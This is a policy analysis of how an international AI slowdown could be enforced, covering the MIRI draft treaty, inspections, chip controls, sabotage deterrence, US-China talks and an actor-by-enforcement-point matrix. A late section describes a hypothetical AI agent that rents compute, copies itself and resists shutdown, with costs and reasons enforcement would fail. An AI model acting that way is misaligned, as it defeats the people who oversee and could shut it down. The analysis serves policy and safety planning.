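An international body could add rules interpreted the same way in every country, inspectors whom rival states will admit, a procedure for accusing a government of cheating, and consequences agreed in advance. Two governments can manage some of this without such a body. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had no central agency, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors. For thirteen years, these inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Satellites also helped check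 compliance. But when the United States accused Russia of violations, no outside body could rule on the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

A slowdown agreed between the United States and China could work the same way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside the staff of AI companies and data centers could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for declared sites, but each government would rely on its own spies and satellites to find hidden ones.

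Other countries are a bigger problem for a two-party deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a US-China agreement with no global enforcement to last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country caught up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why their draft treaty extends well beyond the US and China.

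### Who holds power in the MIRI draft

Article III creates a technical body that runs the inspections and an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director can tighten a compute limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

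Every other country would join as a non-voting member. The council could invite some of them to its discussions, but it could amend the treaty for everyone with only its members' agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above its monitoring threshold, so either country could hold up a run by a company in France or Japan. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is faster and better reflects which countries hold AI power, and they leave room for it to grow. Middle powers would probably demand a seat as a condition of joining.

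Under Article X, members would gather intelligence with their own satellites and intercepted signals, promise not to interfere with one another's collection, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The technical body would collect what members chose to share and pass all of it, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. That rule reassures both governments but could discourage informants. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese site to the technical body, the report would also go to the Chinese government. The draft protects the engineer's identity, but in a small project the details might reveal it, and the site's operators would have time to remove evidence.

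A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search anyone leaving. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year, close to the 18 allowed under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. But New START's inspectors went to declared bases, while these 20 inspections would have to cover every suspicious building in a country the size of China.

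The consensus rule is a serious flaw because it lets China and the United States, the two members most able to build superintelligence, veto inspections on their own territory. The council also needs consensus to decide whether a member has broken the treaty, so either country could block a finding against itself. In practice, the council could formally discipline only the other members.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. If one refused an inspection, the other could treat the refusal as evidence and decide for itself what to do. It would be better to let inspections go ahead unless most of a larger council objected, because a refusal would then break the treaty instead of being allowed by it.

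Speed is another difficulty. Under Article XI, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a quick violation would be over before the explanation was due. The procedure could still stop a long run or a series of runs.

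### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have achieved

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have done well at checking what governments declare. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues cite its 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. OPCW members declared 97 production plants, and by July 2023 the agency had confirmed the destruction of all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

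Nuclear inspectors have had more trouble finding what governments hide. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret enrichment program, some of it in other buildings at a complex they were inspecting. The agency learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared. States can choose whether to accept it.

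The two agencies handle a suspected site very differently, and the draft borrows from both.

| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 35 states | 41 states | The United States and China at first |
| Who can stop an inspection of a suspected site | The accused state, by refusing entry | Three-quarters of the council, by voting against it | Either council member |
| Time allowed for access | Usually 24 hours, under the Additional Protocol | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the council's decision |
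| After a finding of cheating | Report to the UN Security Council | Loss of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, a recommendation to use force |

The OPCW's rule is the strongest on paper, because an accused state can block an inspection only with the support of a large majority. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared exposing their intelligence sources, inviting an inspection in return, or finding nothing. Members of an AI treaty would need to use this power routinely. The treaty might require a minimum number of inspections each year, so that requesting one no longer amounted to an accusation.

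A finding of cheating has often led to years of argument. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision and made a deal with Washington, but left the treaty in 2003. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. With Iran, more than four years passed between the exposure of the Natanz plant and the first UN sanctions.

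Syria's use of chemical weapons shows how a powerful ally can hinder enforcement. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 its air force used sarin again. Within three days, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. But Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The United States and China also have Security Council vetoes, so a treaty that relied on the Council to punish violations could never be enforced against either of them.

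### Chips as a reason to join

The draft's main reward for members is access to chips. Under Article VI, members could generally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would be denied by default. Outsiders would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, including many of those in phones and cars. In return, members would have to register their chip clusters within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

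The NPT made a similar offer of civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Its history shows that the offer loses force when suppliers make exceptions. India never signed the treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the main supplier countries, at the United States' urging, agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. Suppliers under an AI treaty would face the same temptation with any holdout rich enough to place large orders.

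Access to chips would matter most to countries that can't make their own, such as the Gulf states and most of Southeast Asia. China has less to gain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as the country builds its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is probably many years behind. Beijing would be more interested in chipmaking machines. Under the draft, these are harder to get than chips, even for members, because each sale needs the council's consent, which gives Washington a veto.

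Denying supplies and services to a holdout works slowly if it already has chips. A country with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, 270 times the draft's ceiling, and could keep its chips running for years without buying more. Members could refuse it spare parts, and Scher and colleagues suggest they could also bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models in member countries. These measures would hurt its economy but not reduce its training capacity.

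A holdout with chip factories is more dangerous because it could equip others. If the Netherlands or South Korea stayed out, members would lose control over EUV machines or most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, respectively. The United States could press either country hard, since both depend on American technology and military protection. China could also press them, as a large customer.

Taiwan is a special case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and few governments recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to its arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, under which inspectors visit its nuclear facilities although it is not a party to the NPT. A similar arrangement for AI would be more sensitive, because Beijing claims Taiwan and would have half the votes on the council overseeing the island's most valuable factories. Taiwan might accept American or neutral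 inspectors, but it seems very unlikely to welcome Chinese ones.

### When a member may use force

Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in an emergency, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and state what would end the attack, and it must not annex territory or change the government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

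The council reviews the action only afterward, with no prior vote, and can impose penalties if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. A weak state would therefore have little protection if either power bombed its data centers on mistaken intelligence or used the treaty as a pretext.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs." Training a model is not an armed attack, and states that never joined would not have accepted the draft's wider reading. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a possible weapons program, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in their own defense whatever a treaty says, and that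 explicit rules make abuse less likely. That argument holds only if someone can enforce the rules on the attacker.

Force has also tended to drive inspectors out. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. A strike on a data center could destroy the chips, but the attacker would not know whether a copy of the model had survived, and would have fewer ways to find out.

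A country that left the treaty could still be attacked. Article XV requires a member that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the chemical weapons treaty, and to ship its monitored chips abroad or have them destroyed. A government that wants to leave to train a forbidden model has no reason to comply with these terms. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including kill switches that would let Washington and Beijing shut down each other's chips, and keeping key hardware in third countries. Both would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave.

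### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that rival states could hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to dominating the world through AI or losing control of it, and the threat of sabotage would deter both sides from attempting such a project.

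A government would start by spying on the rival's projects, then covertly spoil training runs, for example through insiders or malicious code. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments explain these steps to one another in advance, build large data centers away from cities, and allow some inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They argue that the standoff already exists, because any data center is vulnerable and no great power would let a rival become unbeatable.

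Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to punish an attacker, which a few surviving missiles are enough to carry out. Sabotage has to stop the project, which is much harder. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

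Holding a rival back through sabotage could take a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs twelve months and each successful attack delays it by three months. The saboteur would have to succeed about four times a year to keep the project from ever finishing. If half its attempts failed, it would need about eight attempts a year, each with some risk of exposure or war. Meanwhile, the rival would learn to defend itself and keep more backups.

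Knowing when to strike is just as hard, because an improvement in training methods isn't visible the way a new reactor or missile silo is, and there is no agreed sign that a project has become intolerable. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in a 2025 critique that the threat needs clearer and earlier red lines. Fear of sabotage would also encourage governments to put their data centers underground, which would make spying less reliable and mistaken attacks more likely.

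Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a company might not spend $50 billion on a data center that a rival had a one in three chance of disabling. But that caution affects large, visible projects, whereas a government that believed superintelligence would decide the next century might accept the risk.

The MIRI draft ultimately relies on the same threat, which Scher and colleagues call "core to the effectiveness of the agreement." The treaty would add a fixed limit and a flow of information, so that a government could see a violation earlier and have more options before attacking.

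### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Neither of the two governments has publicly committed to limiting AI development. Most of what they reportedly agreed comes from officials' accounts, not a signed text.

In May 2026, during President Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. One side's account of the summit isn't enough, because the two sides did not confirm all the same commitments. The White House announced that China would buy over $17 billion of American farm goods a year, but China had not confirmed that figure, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

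The clearest document is a fact sheet the White House released after the September summit, though it is one government's account and not a joint text. It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. China endorsed the talks as an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

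In a November speech, Bessent said the two sides expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). China has experience to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that its regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing for models without dramatically slowing innovation. Shared tests would help define which models are dangerous, but they would not bind either side to stop building them.

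Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. By comparison, in November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written summaries.

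After meeting Xi, Trump said the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad. That would keep more chips under American law but leave Washington with less to offer countries it wanted in a treaty.

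Days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He might still accept a deal between two presidents, particularly one that each country checked for itself. But a technical body whose director could lower compute limits overnight is close to what he says he will never accept. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had asked the two governments to use their September meeting to create more time for AI control. None of the announcements since then includes a slowdown.

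Chinese officials who already suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back would find support in what Washington did and said around the Shenzhen meeting. It issued its rule on chip rentals three days before the meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A limit that froze each side at its current level would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips or a lower ceiling for the leading country.

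Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty gradually, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, then secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems and the data centers that run them, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel is part of the second step. Advance notice could follow without inspectors or a new agency. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before launching long-range missiles, and each could check the warnings with its own satellites. Large data centers are also visible from orbit, so the United States and China could each check how honest the other's notices were before accepting a limit.

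## Which enforcement points work against firms, rogue groups and states?

A treaty between Washington and Beijing would bind two governments, but those who might break a limit range from companies with more than a million chips to groups that could hide a few hundred at best, so an enforcement point that stops one may do nothing about another. The Compute Pause Button uses the example of a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a useful test because it falls between the lowest and highest proposed ceilings. Exceeding it takes about 3,700 H100s running for ninety days at 35 percent utilization.

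### What each actor could muster

OpenAI could pass that ceiling in about five hours if it put all its chips on one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 the company was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s. Its estimates for the others are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The estimates have wide ranges, especially for Google DeepMind, because Google doesn't report how it divides its chips.

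These companies can easily afford a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and its *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Most of a leading lab's research computing goes to experiments, data generation and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it paid for those final runs. The estimate covers only one company in one year. A competitor who learns which experiments succeeded could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost, so smaller actors could do more with the resources they have.

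A smaller firm, such as a startup with $100 million for compute and a few dozen engineers, would have to rent chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $3.26 an hour for a reserved H100 in November 2026. At that price, the startup could rent about 14,000 H100s for ninety days and perform almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-4's training compute. It might not find that many, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 percent of H100 listings. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush to rent chips in spring 2026, when H100 prices rose 40 percent.

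Few criminal or ideological groups have had both money and scientists, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. It recruited young scientists and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to mass-produce the nerve agent sarin. Its plant never worked as planned, but the cult killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $31 million, so such a group could pay for one. It would also need people who could keep a difficult run going for up to two years without any of them revealing it. Adapting a published model would be far easier.

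The fourth case is a state outside the treaty that has 20,000 H100s. That number is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten count 3.36 million chips outside China that Epoch AI can't match to a named owner. To buy more, the state would have to find a seller. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, which would pay for about 24,000 H100s at double the normal price.

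A secret program run by the US or Chinese government could be much larger. A site for 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts and cost roughly $5 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $38 billion up front for a one-gigawatt data center. The United States spends around $100 billion a year on intelligence. Power is obtainable too, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

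Recruiting top researchers could expose a secret AI program, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of workers after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Western governments learned the program's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

| Actor | Money for compute | Chips | Skilled staff | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
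|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab (OpenAI) | About $50 billion planned for 2026 | 1.7 million | Thousands of employees | 5 hours | 10 days |
| Smaller firm | $100 million (assumed) | 14,000 rented for ninety days | A few dozen (assumed) | 3 weeks | Beyond its budget |
| Criminal or ideological group | About $30 million (assumed) | Hundreds, hidden | Very few | Up to 2 years | Beyond its budget |
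| Non-member state | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | 20,000 (assumed) | Some, perhaps hired abroad | 2 to 3 weeks | More than 2 years |
| Secret US or Chinese program | About $5 billion for one site | 100,000 (assumed) | Enough, if rivals don't notice | 3 days | 5 to 6 months |

### Actors against enforcement points

In the matrix below, "strong" means the measure would probably stop the actor from finishing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. "Partial" means it would add serious cost, delay or risk, or work only in some circumstances. "Weak" means the actor could ignore it or easily evade it. The ratings are judgments and assume that governments have already set up each measure and are using it.

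| Enforcement point | Leading lab | Smaller firm renting | Criminal or ideological group | Non-member state | Secret US or Chinese program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Partial: stops growth, but existing chips are enough | Weak: rents chips that already exist | Weak: needs few chips | Partial: can't replace chips, but they last for years | Weak: can take chips from its own companies |
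| Chip tracking | Partial: locates chips but doesn't show their use | Weak: never holds a chip | Partial: forces it to buy smuggled chips | Partial: reveals the stock but can't remove it | Partial: limits the hidden stock if rivals can check the count |
| Cloud providers | Partial: can cut off labs that rent, but not Google or Meta | Strong: can't train without them | Partial: stops large rentals better than small ones | Partial: can't affect chips it owns | Weak: has its own chips |
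| Inspections of declared sites | Strong: sites are known and inspectors can shut them down | Partial: may expose the run but not the customer | Weak: would not declare a site | Weak: admits no inspectors | Partial: makes declared chips harder to use |
| Search for hidden sites | Weak: adds little, since its sites are known | Weak: has no sites | Partial: informants may expose it, but satellites won't | Partial: can find a large site but not close it | Partial: depends mostly on spies and defectors |
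| Developer licensing | Strong: courts can reach its executives, money and customers | Partial: misses firms that hide behind foreign companies | Weak: would never apply | Weak: foreign courts can't compel it | Weak: the government would be policing itself |
| Treaty body | Partial: acts through the lab's own government | Partial: leaves fewer countries to move to | Partial: helps police share information | Partial: sanctions are slow and force is risky | Partial: a rival can respond, but the accused can block a finding |

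Some enforcement points are rated strong against companies, which need customers, investors and suppliers who obey the law, but none is rated strong against a state or a criminal group. A leading lab has to go through almost every enforcement point, while a secret government program can avoid cloud providers and licensing with no extra effort. To avoid inspections, though, the program has to build and supply a separate site.

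The ratings would change with the ceiling. At the November rental price, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2.6 billion, far more than the startup or the criminal group has, and the non-member state would need about four and a half years with its 20,000 chips. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, reaching it would cost only about $2.6 million. Many more groups could afford to try, and cloud checks would have to catch customers renting a few hundred chips.

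### The disputed ratings

The strong rating for inspecting a leading lab depends on the power to shut a site down. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this power makes control of declared sites technically sufficient, even if monitoring fails. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheaters could get past today's technical methods, but they had governments in mind. A company would have more trouble deceiving resident inspectors, because any of its engineers could report the deception and the government could protect those who did.

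Inspectors who enforce only a ceiling on single runs would also miss smaller experiments, which use most research compute if the OpenAI estimate for 2024 is typical. A slowdown therefore needs licensing as well as inspections.

Cloud checks on the leading labs could become less useful if the labs buy their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so their cloud providers could enforce a limit on them today. But both companies are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. A license condition written now would still apply after such a purchase.

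Sources disagree most over whether secret programs can be detected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. That conclusion is most persuasive for private groups, since Koopmanschap, Barten and MIRI's own Rahman are less confident about detecting programs run by states.

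Plan A's supporters rely more on company records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, investigators would find most chips in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This would work well against a criminal group that bought chips through dealers. If China ran a secret program, the records would show the first buyer but not necessarily where the chips went.

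A secret American program would also be hard to find because American companies own so many chips. Five of them owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they hold the same share of 20.2 million chips, 1 percent of their stock is about 140,000 chips, more than enough for the program. Chinese inspectors would need to check the American count to within a fraction of a percent to rule out such a program.

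Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few non-member states, and that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably carry out such threats. But attacking another country, particularly one with nuclear weapons, is much more dangerous than stopping a company at home. Enforcement against non-member states would rate as "strong" only if governments were willing to take that risk, and the threat of force may not deter a state that doubts they are.

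### AI agents that rent their own compute

An AI system that could obtain computers, copy itself onto them and resist being shut down would be a sixth kind of actor. Barnett calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and notes that not every system with it would be dangerous.

Such a system would need far less computing power than a developer because it would already be trained. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of eight B200s, which would cost about $46,000 a month to rent at the median on-demand price of $7.99 per chip per hour. An agent might earn or steal that much, or it could use hardware that someone else was paying for.

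Cloud providers would be the main enforcement point, but they would be only partly effective at best. An AI agent's rental is far too small to fall under a rule aimed at training runs, so providers would have to verify a person or company behind every customer renting even one large server. That would inconvenience many legitimate users and not stop an agent with a human accomplice. Declared data centers could do more by allowing only approved models to run, but that would not help if the agent reached an undeclared machine.

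Controls on chip factories, licensing and a treaty could prevent a developer from training the system, but would have little effect on copies already running. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even those might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded. Enforcement against such a system is most useful before anyone trains or releases it.

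### Measures that cover each other's gaps

Chip tracking and cloud checks work best together, because tracking applies to people who hold chips and cloud checks apply to people who rent them. Chinese companies have both held and rented chips. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. The chips would stay in large data centers that officials can track, and cloud providers could check the small buyers.

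Production tracking makes the search for hidden sites easier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A site drawing 10 megawatts, about the smallest satellites can reliably identify, holds 10,000 H100s today. If that growth continued, a site with the same power supply could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in five years. Tracking every new chip would prevent this by limiting a hidden site to the chips it had when the treaty began.

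Licensing and inspections can expose omissions in each other's records, because an inspector at the data center can count chips that the company's schedule omits. A company hiding a training run would have to keep both sets of records consistent with its electricity use.

### Measures that fail together

Several layers of enforcement may depend on the same government. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security handles chip export licenses, reports on sales in Southeast Asia and the limit on chip rentals. All three could fail at once if a president stopped enforcing them, and the AI Diffusion Rule has already failed after a change of administration. Independent evaluators, state laws and a treaty with outside inspectors would reduce this risk.

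Barnett mapped how 15 developments that could weaken control over AI affect one another. When a state refuses international verification, it becomes harder to find existing chips, track new ones and trust the monitors on declared chips. Registries, factory records and sensors are therefore likely to fail together against such a state. A war between the United States and China could also make them all fail together.

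Rules based on the same compute threshold can fail together. A license requirement, a rental limit and an exemption for small clusters can all fail to cover the same developer once better methods make large runs unnecessary. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days. If methods improved threefold each year, three years later the same run would achieve what takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Whistleblower rewards don't depend on a threshold, and a registry of every chip would still be useful, although finding small violations would cost more.

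### What has to come first

Some measures are of little use until others are in place.

| Measure | What it needs first | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on cloud rentals | An office that adds up each customer's rentals across providers and countries | Customers split their rentals |
| Search for hidden sites | A count of existing chips and control over new ones | Nobody knows when the search is finished, and new chips keep arriving |
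| Sensors at declared data centers | A right of entry and a full list of chips | Owners can refuse access or leave out the chips that matter |
| Checks that a chip is in its approved location | Secure hardware in new chips | Older chips escape the checks |
| Inspections between rival states | Agreed rules on access and on what counts as refusal | A dispute can outlast a training run |
| A low compute ceiling | All of the above | Only honest companies obey it |

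The registry should start at the factory because many chips are always in transit. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months after that. If the world's stock triples in a year, one month's deliveries equal about a tenth of the installed stock, or roughly 2 million chips. Officials who registered chips only when data centers switched them on would miss far more chips than a secret program needs.

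Barnett also rates how hard each failure would be to reverse, which helps set priorities. He thinks it would be difficult to regain control of chips that have spread too widely to track, and almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model. But if governments discovered that somebody had fooled their monitoring equipment, they could replace it or turn off the chips. Chip records and protection against model theft are therefore more urgent than perfect detectors.

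Governments can start several of these measures without a rival's consent. They can protect whistleblowers, give evaluators a legal right to enter the leading labs, and require chipmakers and cloud providers to report. These steps would cover the companies that hold the most computing power and would not affect most ordinary users. They would also give each government a record that it could offer to share during treaty talks.

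A government could quickly order the leading labs to pause while it was still building the chip registry, though enforcement against smaller firms and foreign states would be weak at first. Those gaps would matter more the longer the pause lasted, because those firms and states would have time to get closer to the level where the labs stopped.
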